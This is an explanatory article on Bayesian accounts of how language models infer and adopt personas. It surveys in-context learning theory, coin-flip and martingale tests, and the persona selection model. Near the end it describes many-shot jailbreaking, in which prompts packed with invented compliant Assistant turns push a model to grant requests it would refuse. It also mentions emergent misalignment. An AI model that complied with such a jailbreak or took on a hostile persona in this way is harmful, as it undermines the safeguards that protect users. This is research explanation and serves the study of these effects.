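# Bayesian models of how language models infer and adopt personas

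## Characters, training and Bayes' rule

Bayesian models of persona inference are mathematical accounts of how a language model comes to write like one kind of speaker rather than another. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from the writing of all kinds of people, so it can continue a physics lecture, a forum argument or a villain's monologue, usually in a way that fits the speaker. Since about 2022, several researchers have proposed that this works like inference from evidence. In their view, the words in a prompt or the examples used in training make some speakers more probable and others less, and the model's output shifts to match. Bayesian models calculate these changes in probability with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

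### How a language model becomes an assistant

Formally, a language model is a conditional probability distribution. Given a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the many internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The words that come next often depend on who is speaking. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave a version of GPT-3 a short story about a character called Pat watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story introduced Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When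 Pat was instead someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the bowling ball would land first, then corrected the mistake.

A persona is a kind of speaker or character, with its own typical responses, that a language model can imitate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) calls the word's usual meaning vague and defines a persona more precisely as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Under this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what that person will write.

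Developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot by formatting the text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and having the model write the Assistant's turns. This works to some extent even without further training. In 2021, Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request, so that a helpful reply became the most probable continuation. Each example is called a shot. When examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, this is called in-context learning. Post-training, the second phase of development, does change the weights. Developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and the Assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate answers and making harmful or mistaken ones less likely.

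Prompting and post-training are quite different computationally, but the Bayesian proposal treats both as ways of supplying evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, three researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, named and summarized this proposal in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). According to the paper, pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, which includes competing hypotheses about the Assistant, for instance that it is helpful, or rude, or manipulative. Each training episode, made up of an input x and an output y, is evidence about these hypotheses. Those on which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and those that predict the opposite lose weight. Post-training therefore produces a posterior distribution over Assistant personas, which the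 text of each conversation conditions further. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated the idea. Their predecessors, they write, include Andreas, janus (a pseudonymous essayist), and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Another forerunner, Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), described a prior over text-generating processes that a prompt updates in a "roughly-bayesian way".

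Marks and colleagues expect a distribution over characters to remain after post-training, though the word "selection" can suggest that training picks out one character and discards the rest. They also do not assert that the Assistant is a single coherent persona across contexts. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an analogy. A chatbot asked to think of an object without naming it gives answers that agree with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some objects, but the chatbot does not fix on one. If the player gives up and asks for the object, a regenerated reply may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. A conversation narrows the range of characters in the same way, without having to settle on one.

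Marks and colleagues do not claim that their model is exhaustive, and they leave open whether a trained system might pursue goals that belong to no persona. In a plain-language summary, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that they fully explain that behavior or that the account will still hold after much longer and more intensive post-training.

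On a stricter reading, fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) only conditions the original text predictor on new evidence. Marks and colleagues judge this somewhat too strong, partly because of a coin-flip experiment. They wrote a user's message promising the model a pleasant task, a probability puzzle about dice, if a coin landed heads, and a repugnant one, a script for poisoning a city's water, if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the post-trained model favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, whereas its pretrained predecessor typically gave both outcomes about even chances. The unfinished sentence was the user's, so new evidence about the Assistant gave a pure predictor no obvious reason to change the coin's odds. Marks and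 colleagues mention possible explanations that keep the persona picture, such as the Assistant's traits carrying over to other characters, but any such explanation requires something beyond Bayes' rule.

There is better evidence for the milder claim that post-training works on material inherited from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted steering vectors from successive stages of pretraining. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Vectors from early in pretraining still changed the behaviour of the finished, post-trained model, so the traits evidently have a common internal basis before and after post-training. This does not show that post-training changes the strength of traits by the amounts Bayes' rule would prescribe. Testing that would require measuring those changes.

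### Two personas and ten answers

Suppose that the Assistant could be only one of two personas, a helpful one and a hostile one. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence. Let the prior odds of the hostile persona be 1 to 1,000. The prompt then shows a series of the Assistant's earlier answers, all of them cynical. The hostile persona gives a cynical answer with probability 0.9. The helpful persona has its bad days and gives one with probability 0.3. These two numbers are likelihoods: each is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Their quotient, 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, is the likelihood ratio. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence, and in terms of odds Bayes' rule reads:

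posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The hostile persona gives a cynical answer with probability 0.9 and the other persona with probability 0.3, so each cynical answer multiplies the odds of the hostile persona by 3. The probability that the next answer is cynical is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, weighted by the personas' posterior probabilities.

| Cynical answers so far | Odds, hostile to helpful | Probability of the hostile persona | Probability that the next answer is cynical |
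|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 27 to 1,000 | 2.6% | 32% |
| 6 | 729 to 1,000 | 42% | 55% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 1,000 | 69% | 71% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1,000 | 98% | 89% |

The hostile persona becomes the most probable at the seventh answer and has about 98% of the probability after the tenth. An observer who saw only the behaviour in the last column would notice almost no change over the first three answers and then a steep one, although each answer was equally strong evidence.

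Each cynical answer adds the same amount, the logarithm of 3 or about 1.1, to the log odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. This is because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The hostile persona starts at about −6.9, and the two personas are equally probable at zero. An answer that is not cynical has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, so it subtracts about 1.9 and cancels nearly two cynical answers.

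### What the informal account leaves blank

The starting numbers in that example were invented. Doing the same arithmetic for a real language model requires four things that the informal account doesn't specify: the set of personas, their prior weights, the probability of each response under each persona, and the rule for updating the weights on evidence.

Andreas devised an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one list of propositions, B-type authors believe a different list, and O-type authors believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes only propositions they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no indication of authorship, and trained a small neural network to predict them. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with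 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new article.

Because the ingredients are known, one can calculate the accuracy of perfect inference. Assume that the two lists are equally long and do not overlap, that authors draw from them at random, and that each token is one proposition. An O-type author will draw all five propositions from a single list in one article out of sixteen, and even an ideal reasoner will attribute those articles to an A-type or a B-type author. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so the best possible accuracy is 47 in 48, or about 98%. On those assumptions, the network's internal state held nearly all the information about authorship that the text contained. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, enabled a comparable check for small transformers, the type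 of network behind current language models. They trained the transformers on artificial sequences, such as rolls of biased dice. Because they had chosen the dice, they could write down the exact posterior after any series of rolls.

Nobody has an inventory of the personas in a model trained on the internet, and it isn't clear what the list should contain. A persona might be a person, a character type, or one of Nardo's text-generating processes, which include whole scenes with several people. A sarcastic but helpful adviser could be a separate persona or a blend of two others, and the choice changes the prior weights of all the other personas. Updating also can't add a persona missing from a fixed list, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. Marks and colleagues point out that no persona from pretraining knows the syntax Anthropic's models use to operate software tools.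 They describe post-training as teaching the model that the Assistant knows it. To accommodate this, a formal model must either include personas with room for unknown skills or let the list grow during training.

The prior weights are no easier to determine. In Nardo's formulation they depend on the training data, the network's architecture and the training algorithm together, so counting the villains in the training data would not be enough to estimate them. The weights matter a good deal, though less than one might guess. If the hostile persona began at odds of 1 to 1,000,000 instead of 1 to 1,000, it would take thirteen cynical answers instead of seven to make it the more probable persona.

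For the likelihoods, Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of person would give a certain response. We can tell by common sense that cynicism is more typical of hostile people than of helpful ones, but not whether the likelihood ratio is 3 or 2. At a ratio of 2, the hostile persona becomes the more probable one only with the tenth answer. The ratio also varies with the situation, because a curt reply to an insult reveals less about a speaker than a curt reply to a polite question.

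The update rule of adding up log odds is correct only if the answers are independent once the persona is fixed, so ten copies of one cynical remark should not count as ten pieces of evidence. Post-training makes small adjustments to a network's weights, and no theorem guarantees that these adjustments multiply the odds of each persona by the likelihood ratio. One example in training may shift the odds more or less than the same example in a prompt, so a quantitative model needs a conversion factor between them.

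*R²A* (2026), a paper on making models follow persona instructions, expresses a model's behaviour as an integral over persona states. The integrand is the probability of selecting a state multiplied by the probability of a response given that state. This clearly separates choosing a character from playing it well. But the expression can fit any behaviour, and so rules nothing out, unless a theorist restricts the two factors.

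### Which predictions need the numbers

Some predictions don't require Bayes' rule. Anyone who thinks of a chatbot as playing a character will expect cynical answers in the prompt to lead to more of them. The same reasoning predicts at least the direction of emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Marks and colleagues also apply it to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long prompt full of compliant answers leads the Assistant to grant requests it would normally refuse. They call such a prompt "overwhelming evidence" that the Assistant complies with everything. Predicting how many examples are needed, however, requires a prior and a likelihood ratio.

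A single measurement cannot determine both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio. With prior odds of 1 to 100 and a likelihood ratio of 2, the hostile persona becomes the more probable one at the seventh answer, just as it did with odds of 1 to 1,000 and a ratio of 3. After ten answers, its probability is 91% in the first case and 98% in the second. An experimenter might distinguish the two cases by recording the probability after every answer, but not by recording only when the character changes. This leaves open which facts about language models a theorist can predict only with such numbers, and which anyone would expect from talk of characters alone.

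## In-context learning as inference about a hidden source

The earliest mathematical theory of this kind concerns hidden sources of text in general, of which a persona is one kind. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why a language model can pick up a task from a prompt without being trained to learn from examples. For example, if a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

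Xie and colleagues trace in-context learning to predicting long documents. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so its earlier sentences contain clues to the next one, and a network must use those clues to predict it well. When the network processes a prompt, the examples serve as clues to what they have in common. The 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* credits Xie and colleagues with first interpreting in-context learning as Bayesian inference.

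### Documents as a mixture of sources

The theory starts with an imaginary process that generates the pretraining text. For each document, the process draws a hidden source θ from a prior p(θ) and then draws the document's tokens from that source. Xie and colleagues call the source a concept. Each source is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between internal states and emits one token at each step. Each source has its own probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the current state. A source for short biographies would usually go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation.

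A predictor has access to the tokens but not to θ. The best it can do is to average the predictions of all the sources, giving each source its posterior weight:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, θ) × p(θ | text), summed over all sources θ

Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive distribution. In the example of the hostile and the helpful persona, the probability of another cynical answer was such an average over two sources. Xie and colleagues assume pretraining has succeeded completely, so the model's output equals the average exactly. The next step is to calculate how the posterior weights change as the prompt grows.

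Let θ* be the source behind all the examples in the prompt, and let n be the number of examples. Bayes' rule gives the weight of any other source θ relative to θ*:

weight of θ / weight of θ* = [p(θ) / p(θ*)] × exp(n × r(θ))

Here r(θ) is the log-likelihood ratio of θ to θ* for the whole prompt, divided by n, so it is the average amount one example adds to the log odds of θ. If r(θ) settles at a negative number, the exponential shrinks towards zero and eventually outweighs any prior odds in favour of θ. At −0.5 per example, ten examples multiply the odds of θ by 0.007, and twenty multiply them by 0.00005. If this happens to every rival source, the posterior concentrates on θ*, and the model predicts as θ* would, although its weights have not changed.

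### When the right source wins

The proof is difficult because prompts do not look like documents. After "German", a biography might continue with "physicist", but it would hardly ever continue with "Mahatma Gandhi". Because the jumps between examples are so unusual, even the correct source, θ*, gives the whole prompt a low probability. A wrong source might make those jumps more likely, and each jump would then raise its posterior probability relative to that of θ*.

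Xie and colleagues deal with this by comparing two quantities for each example. One is the evidence within the example. For the token in position j, let KL_j(θ) be the average log-likelihood ratio by which that token favours θ* over θ (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The other is the most that the junction can contribute in the wrong direction. The right source wins if, for every rival θ and for examples of k tokens,

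KL_1(θ) + KL_2(θ) + … + KL_k(θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

ε_start accounts for the unnatural beginning of each example and equals log(1/c), where c is a lower bound on the probability of any starting state under θ*. ε_delim accounts for the delimiter (the line break or other marker between examples) and is larger when the sources differ more in how likely they are to produce it. If c is 0.01, ε_start is about 4.6 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). If each token contributed 0.5 nats, an example would need at least ten tokens to outweigh ε_start, even if ε_delim were zero.

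When the condition holds, the theorem guarantees that the model's most probable answer matches the most probable answer under θ* as n goes to infinity, so no predictor could have a lower error rate. When the condition fails, more examples may not help, because the evidence and the misleading junctions both grow in proportion to n. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding junctions. For rivals too similar to θ* to meet the condition, Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, because sources that are hard to tell apart also make similar predictions.

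The theorem requires θ* to be among the sources in the pretraining data. It also concerns only the limit, so it doesn't predict how accurate the model will be after five examples or fifty. A simple bound applies to finite prompts. If N sources are equally likely at first, the right one starts with 1/N of the weight in the ideal predictor's average. The predictor's total surprise (negative log-likelihood) over the whole text is therefore at most log N nats higher than if it had known the source from the start. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes a later result of the same form, an error bound of log(N)/τ for a context of τ tokens. With five sources and a hundred tokens, that is about 0.016 nats per token. The bound limits only the total extra surprise, so it doesn't determine the shape of the learning curve.

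### The GINC dataset

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated text from known sources. Their dataset, GINC (Generative In-Context learning), contains 1,000 documents with about ten million tokens, drawn in equal proportions from five hidden Markov models. The vocabulary consists of 50, 100 or 150 artificial tokens. The researchers trained small networks on these documents, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples of three to ten tokens each. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose with both the number and length of the examples.

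They also removed parts of the set-up to see what the effect depended on. A transformer trained on documents from a single source did not improve with more examples, and neither did one trained on random transitions, even though it had seen every possible pair of adjacent tokens. Varied text was therefore not enough without a persistent source in each document. The network also failed on prompts from five sources that were absent from pretraining.

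Some results went beyond the theory. The following table shows results for a vocabulary of 50 and prompts that each contain 64 ten-token examples. Validation loss is the average surprise per token on documents held out from training.

| Network | Validation loss | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
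| LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network) | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM predicted ordinary documents slightly worse than the larger transformers but did much better on prompts. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because its structure resembles a hidden Markov model. The result also shows a problem with assuming that the network has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly. Prompts are very rare under that distribution, so a network can be quite wrong about them and still have a low average loss. The same would apply to any unusual prompt, including one written to bring out an unusual character.

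The order of the examples mattered too. When Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, the four-layer transformer's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. In another version of GINC, with twelve sources and nearly deterministic transitions, the first few examples made the predictions worse than having none. Xie and colleagues suspect that the distracting format of the prompt was the cause, which would fit the role of the junctions in the proof. Other researchers have since fitted learning curves to models trained on GINC.

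### Bayesian by construction

Bayesian behaviour is the target of training on data like these, whether or not anyone intends it. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, call a transformer "Bayes-filtered" if each of its training sequences is generated by drawing a hidden task from a prior and then drawing the sequence from that task. The term comes from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Ng and colleagues, 2026). A network trained on GINC fits this definition.

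The reason lies in the loss function. Training minimizes the average surprise of the next token, which has two parts:

average surprise = entropy of the true distribution + KL divergence of the predictions from the true distribution

The entropy is the unpredictability that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities, and training can't reduce it. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the predictions equal the true probabilities. In a two-stage process, the true probability of the next token, given the text so far, is the average of its probabilities under each task, weighted by the posterior probability of that task. These averages form the posterior predictive distribution, so a network that reaches the minimum loss must output this distribution at every position, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

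Suppose every training sequence records the flips of a different coin, and all biases from 0 to 1 are equally common. After h heads in n flips, the posterior predictive probability of heads is (h + 1) / (n + 2). A perfectly trained network would therefore give heads a probability of 60% after five heads in eight flips. Real networks have limited data, size and training time, and Baker and colleagues note that they only approximate this ideal. The approximation can be close, as in Yan and colleagues' experiments with biased dice.

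Baker and colleagues treat the theory of Xie and colleagues and the persona selection model as versions of the idea that a network holds a posterior over hidden predictive models. But the guarantee doesn't carry over from GINC to the web. Nobody generated web text by drawing sources from a known prior, so nobody can calculate the posterior predictive distribution that a model should match. One can always describe web text as a mixture, if necessary by treating every document as its own source, but this rules nothing out until a theorist specifies the sources, for example as a limited set of personas that remain stable throughout a document. Training on the web might produce a model that predicts well but doesn't behave as though it is inferring a persona from that set. Post-training weakens the argument further when developers reward preferred answers instead of minimizing surprise on a fixed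 body of text.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

Even in synthetic experiments, there is more than one candidate for the prior. The experimenter draws a finite number of training tasks from a wider distribution. A network trained on them could behave as if only those tasks were possible, or as if any task from the wider distribution might occur.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of these happens. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contained up to sixteen pairs (x, y), where x was a random list of eight numbers and y was the sum of the products of matching numbers in x and w, plus noise. The network had to predict y for the next x. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different tasks in the training data and compared the network with two ideal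 predictors.

One ideal predictor assumes that w is among the tasks in the training data. It averages those tasks with weights proportional to exp(−E / 2σ²), where E is a task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. Since σ² was 0.25, each additional unit of squared error multiplied a task's weight by about 0.14. The other ideal predictor is ridge regression, which fits the examples while penalizing large numbers in w. It is the best method if w can be any list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which is how the experimenters chose the tasks.

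With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the memorizing predictor, doing well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more training on the same tasks brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor. Above the threshold, more training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing the tasks would have given a lower training loss.

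Raventós and colleagues therefore call the behaviour non-Bayesian, meaning that it departs from the Bayesian optimum for the tasks in the training data. Ridge regression is itself Bayesian under a different prior. They also tested whether the network was simply blurring together tasks it could not store precisely, but a memorizing predictor with the best possible amount of blurring still did worse than the network on new tasks.

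This suggests that the GINC networks failed on new sources partly because they had trained on only five. A network with a broad prior would also not be limited to a fixed list of personas, and might infer a character that no author in its training data ever wrote. Results on lists of eight numbers cannot show whether web text contains enough variety of character for this.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed that the change from one predictor to the other is itself a Bayesian update, made during training. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task and on a simpler problem with urns. In the urn problem, each training sequence records draws from one of D urns with different mixtures of coloured balls. A memorizing predictor M works out which of the D urns is in use. A generalizing predictor G estimates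 the mixture from the colours drawn so far and allows for any urn. Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as a weighted average of M and G. After N training steps, the weights follow from

log odds of M over G = c × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is on the training data, so it measures the evidence for memorizing. ΔK is a penalty for M's greater complexity, and acts as a prior against it. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and raising the compressed size to a power β. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence and the network generalizes. Later, the evidence may outweigh the penalty, and the network starts to memorize. More urns make M more complex, which delays the switch to memorizing.

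The formula has three adjustable parameters, c, α and β. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to some of the trained networks and predicted the outputs of the others. The average R² (the proportion of variance explained) was 0.97 for regression, agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the rank correlation between predictions and outputs was 0.97 for the urns. The formula also predicted that the time before a network starts memorizing grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and the experiments largely confirmed this. In the urn problem, networks trained on very diverse data still moved slowly towards memorizing, which contradicts the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training leads only towards the general solution.

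The first term in this formula grows as N^(1−α), because the loss of a neural network typically falls as a power law. It would grow in proportion to N if each training step counted as a full, independent piece of evidence. If α were 0.5, four times as much training would supply only twice as much evidence. Any theory that treats training as evidence is affected by this exponent, and the informal account of post-training lacks such a conversion factor. The result here applies to two predictors in small networks, and Wurgaft and colleagues list the restriction to two predictors as a limitation. They conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on which prior and which computational constraints one assumes.

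### Coin flips and language models

Experimenters can test models trained on web text with prompts about a coin, because they can calculate the ideal answer, which isn't possible for ordinary prompts. These tests measure implicit inference, which is how the probability of the next token changes with the text. Explicit probabilistic reasoning, where a model works through a probability problem in words, is a different ability.

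In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that several small open models assigned to "heads" and "tails". Before being given any evidence, all of the models favoured heads across fifty differently worded prompts. Models without instruction tuning (post-training to follow instructions) generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever bias they were told the coin had. Models with instruction tuning matched the stated bias somewhat better, especially when they were told the coin always landed on the same side.

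Examples worked better than descriptions. As few as three coin flips brought the predictions much closer to the true bias, though a gap remained even after a hundred. Larger models did no better. In a series of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest was usually further from the correct distribution than the smaller ones.

Gupta and colleagues then examined how the predictions changed from flip to flip, using sequences of a hundred flips in which the coin landed heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, starting from values that represent the prior. It fitted the general shape of the predictions but reacted too slowly to the change in the coin's bias. A version with forgetting fitted better. Before adding each new flip, it multiplies both counts by a discount factor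 γ, so a flip from ten steps earlier has only γ^10 the weight of a new one. The total weight of all the flips never exceeds that of 1 / (1 − γ) new ones.

The table gives this maximum for the three models that Gupta and colleagues fitted both with and without instruction tuning.

| Model | γ without tuning | Maximum weight, in flips | γ with tuning | Maximum weight, in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
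| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most errors come from poor priors. They describe the discount as slight, but most of these values imply a very short memory. However, the coin changed halfway through, and a Bayesian who thought that possible would also give more weight to recent flips. The experiment does not show how the models would treat a coin that stayed the same.

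Forgetting on this scale would considerably affect how a model infers personas. In the earlier example, the hostile persona became the more probable one at the seventh cynical answer. If the evidence from old answers faded with a γ of 0.88 while the prior did not fade, this would happen at the eleventh answer, and the persona's probability would never rise above about 91%. With a γ of 0.47, it would never become the more probable one, however long the prompt. Informal descriptions of models as playing characters don't predict such a limit. Measurements are needed to establish whether evidence about characters fades as evidence about coins does.

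### Predictions that drift

A stricter test is whether a model's predictions stay the same on average when it conditions on its own output. After five heads in eight flips of a coin of unknown bias, the ideal predictor puts the probability of heads at 60%. If it generates the ninth flip itself, its prediction for the tenth rises to 7/11 after heads and falls to 6/11 after tails. Weighted by the probabilities of those two outcomes, the average is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 60%. The average doesn't change because a generated flip provides no information about the coin. A predictor that moved to 70% after heads and 55% after tails would average 64%, so conditioning on its own output would make it more confident of heads on average.

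A sequence of predictions that stays level on average in this way is a martingale. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use this property to test whether in-context learning is Bayesian. If a coin's flips are independent once its bias is fixed, their order carries no information, and the sequence is called exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, any predictor that treats an unlimited sequence as exchangeable is equivalent to Bayesian inference about some hidden quantity. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so a model whose predictions drift on average is not doing Bayesian inference about a fixed coin, whatever the prior.

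The property also gives a prediction about characters. In the two-persona example, the answer after six cynical ones has a 55% probability of being cynical. Suppose the chatbot generates many separate continuations from that point without further input. Some will settle into hostility and others into helpfulness, but the proportion of cynical answers across all of them should still be 55% at any later point. If that proportion rises steadily, something other than inference about a fixed persona is affecting the answers.

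Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a series of observations, let it generate many continuations and compared these with those of a Bayesian reference model. In one experiment the observations were fifty flips of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Over 25 more flips, most models stayed within the range expected of the reference model, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Over 100, the predictions drifted more often. When the observations were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in further runs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a third experiment, which used short texts about patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

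Falck and colleagues also measured whether the spread of the continuations narrowed at the proper rate as the number of observed flips grew. It narrowed too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after few observations. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the reference. Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

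A different prior would not explain the models' failures, because the prior hardly matters after fifty observed flips. In one of the tests, two quite different priors gave almost the same expected range. Accumulated error, which Falck and colleagues discuss, is a more serious possible explanation. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step would go wrong at least once in 25 steps with a probability of 22%, and in 100 steps with a probability of 63%. A model could therefore be approximately Bayesian at each step and still fail over long continuations. This might explain the results for long series of coin flips, but it would less easily explain the failures over shorter ones.

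The forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found can't explain the drift. A predictor with discounted counts depends on the order of the flips, but its predictions still stay level on average when it generates flips itself. The two experiments therefore show separate departures from the ideal. The discounted predictor also passes the martingale test without being Bayesian, so passing the test doesn't prove that a model is Bayesian.

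### Replies and newer tests

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, argue that transformers are not built to pass the martingale test. A transformer receives a positional encoding with each token, a set of numbers that indicates the token's place in the sequence. The network needs this encoding to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but the encoding also allows predictions to depend on order when order is irrelevant. Chlon and colleagues propose judging a model by its average performance over all orderings of the same data. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the variation due to order shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and that a transformer trained on coin flips is close to optimal on this average.

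Their experiments support part of the argument. They trained small networks on coin flips with different positional encodings. With no encoding, reordering the flips had practically no effect on the predictions (a variance of about 10^−16). With the standard encodings, the variance was between 10^−8 and 10^−6, equivalent to changes of at most about a tenth of a percentage point in the predicted probability. In a commercial OpenAI model, reordering twenty flips produced a variance of 0.01, equivalent to about ten percentage points. Positional encodings allow predictions to depend on order, but the effect need not be large. The training data are a more likely reason for the difference between the small networks and the commercial model.

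Chlon and colleagues also measured how much the commercial model's prediction for a flip changed when the prompt included one more preceding flip. The average change in log probability fell from 0.74 in sequences of ten flips to 0.26 in sequences of fifty, which they present as support for their theory. For an ideal predictor of a coin with unknown bias, however, the corresponding figures are about 0.11 and 0.02. The model's changes shrank with more evidence, but more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, and were about seven times too large in the short sequences and about thirteen times too large in the long ones.

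Chlon and colleagues are right that exchangeability is the wrong standard for much of language, and they limit their proposal to cases where order is irrelevant. Someone who is polite at first and cynical later is a different character from someone who changes in the other direction. A Bayesian model could include such characters among its hypotheses, and its predictions would then legitimately depend on order. For the models they tested, Falck and colleagues ruled out only inference about a fixed source with independent outputs, which is the kind of source the simplest persona calculations assume.

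*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale test to a more common use of language models, in which a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. The answers drifted at first and then became more stable. Additional training could substantially reduce the drift, and it made the models' stated probabilities more accurate without making their answers worse. This suggests that some of the drift is learned and correctable rather than a fixed limit of the architecture. *BayesBench* (2026) moves the coin test into a conversation, which is closer to how evidence about a character builds up in a chat. A user reports one flip per turn, the Assistant acknowledges each with a single word, and the last message gives the running totals and asks for a prediction.

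*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies inference about a person's preferences. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops stay the same across rounds, so an ideal Bayesian assistant can infer them from the choices. Google's Gemma-2 9B agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations barely more often than chance, which is one time in three. It agreed 69% of the time after fine-tuning on the user's true choices, and 84% of the time when fine-tuned instead on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes.

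The gap between 69% and 84% illustrates a limit of the guarantee for Bayes-filtered transformers, which describes the result of unlimited training but not how close a given amount of training will get. With unlimited training, a network that learned only from true choices would also arrive at the correct posterior probabilities, and its recommendations should then be close to ideal. This amount of fine-tuning left it well short.

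Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to read estimates of the user's preferences from the models' internal activations, much as other researchers have looked inside models for beliefs about personas. The estimates were closer to the correct posterior in the model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations than in the model trained on true choices. The second model also held usable information about the preferences, but used it less in its recommendations. When the researchers transferred internal states from the first model into the second, the second model's recommendations improved, though not to the same level. A model can therefore contain a reasonable posterior and still not act on it, so when its answers depart from Bayes' rule, the answers alone don't show whether it failed to infer the posterior or failed to use it.

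## Power laws in many-shot jailbreaking

The most detailed measurements of how a model responds to evidence about the Assistant's character come from research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) measured how a jailbreak's effect grew as more invented exchanges, up to 256, were placed before the actual request, each showing the Assistant complying.

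### What Anil and colleagues counted

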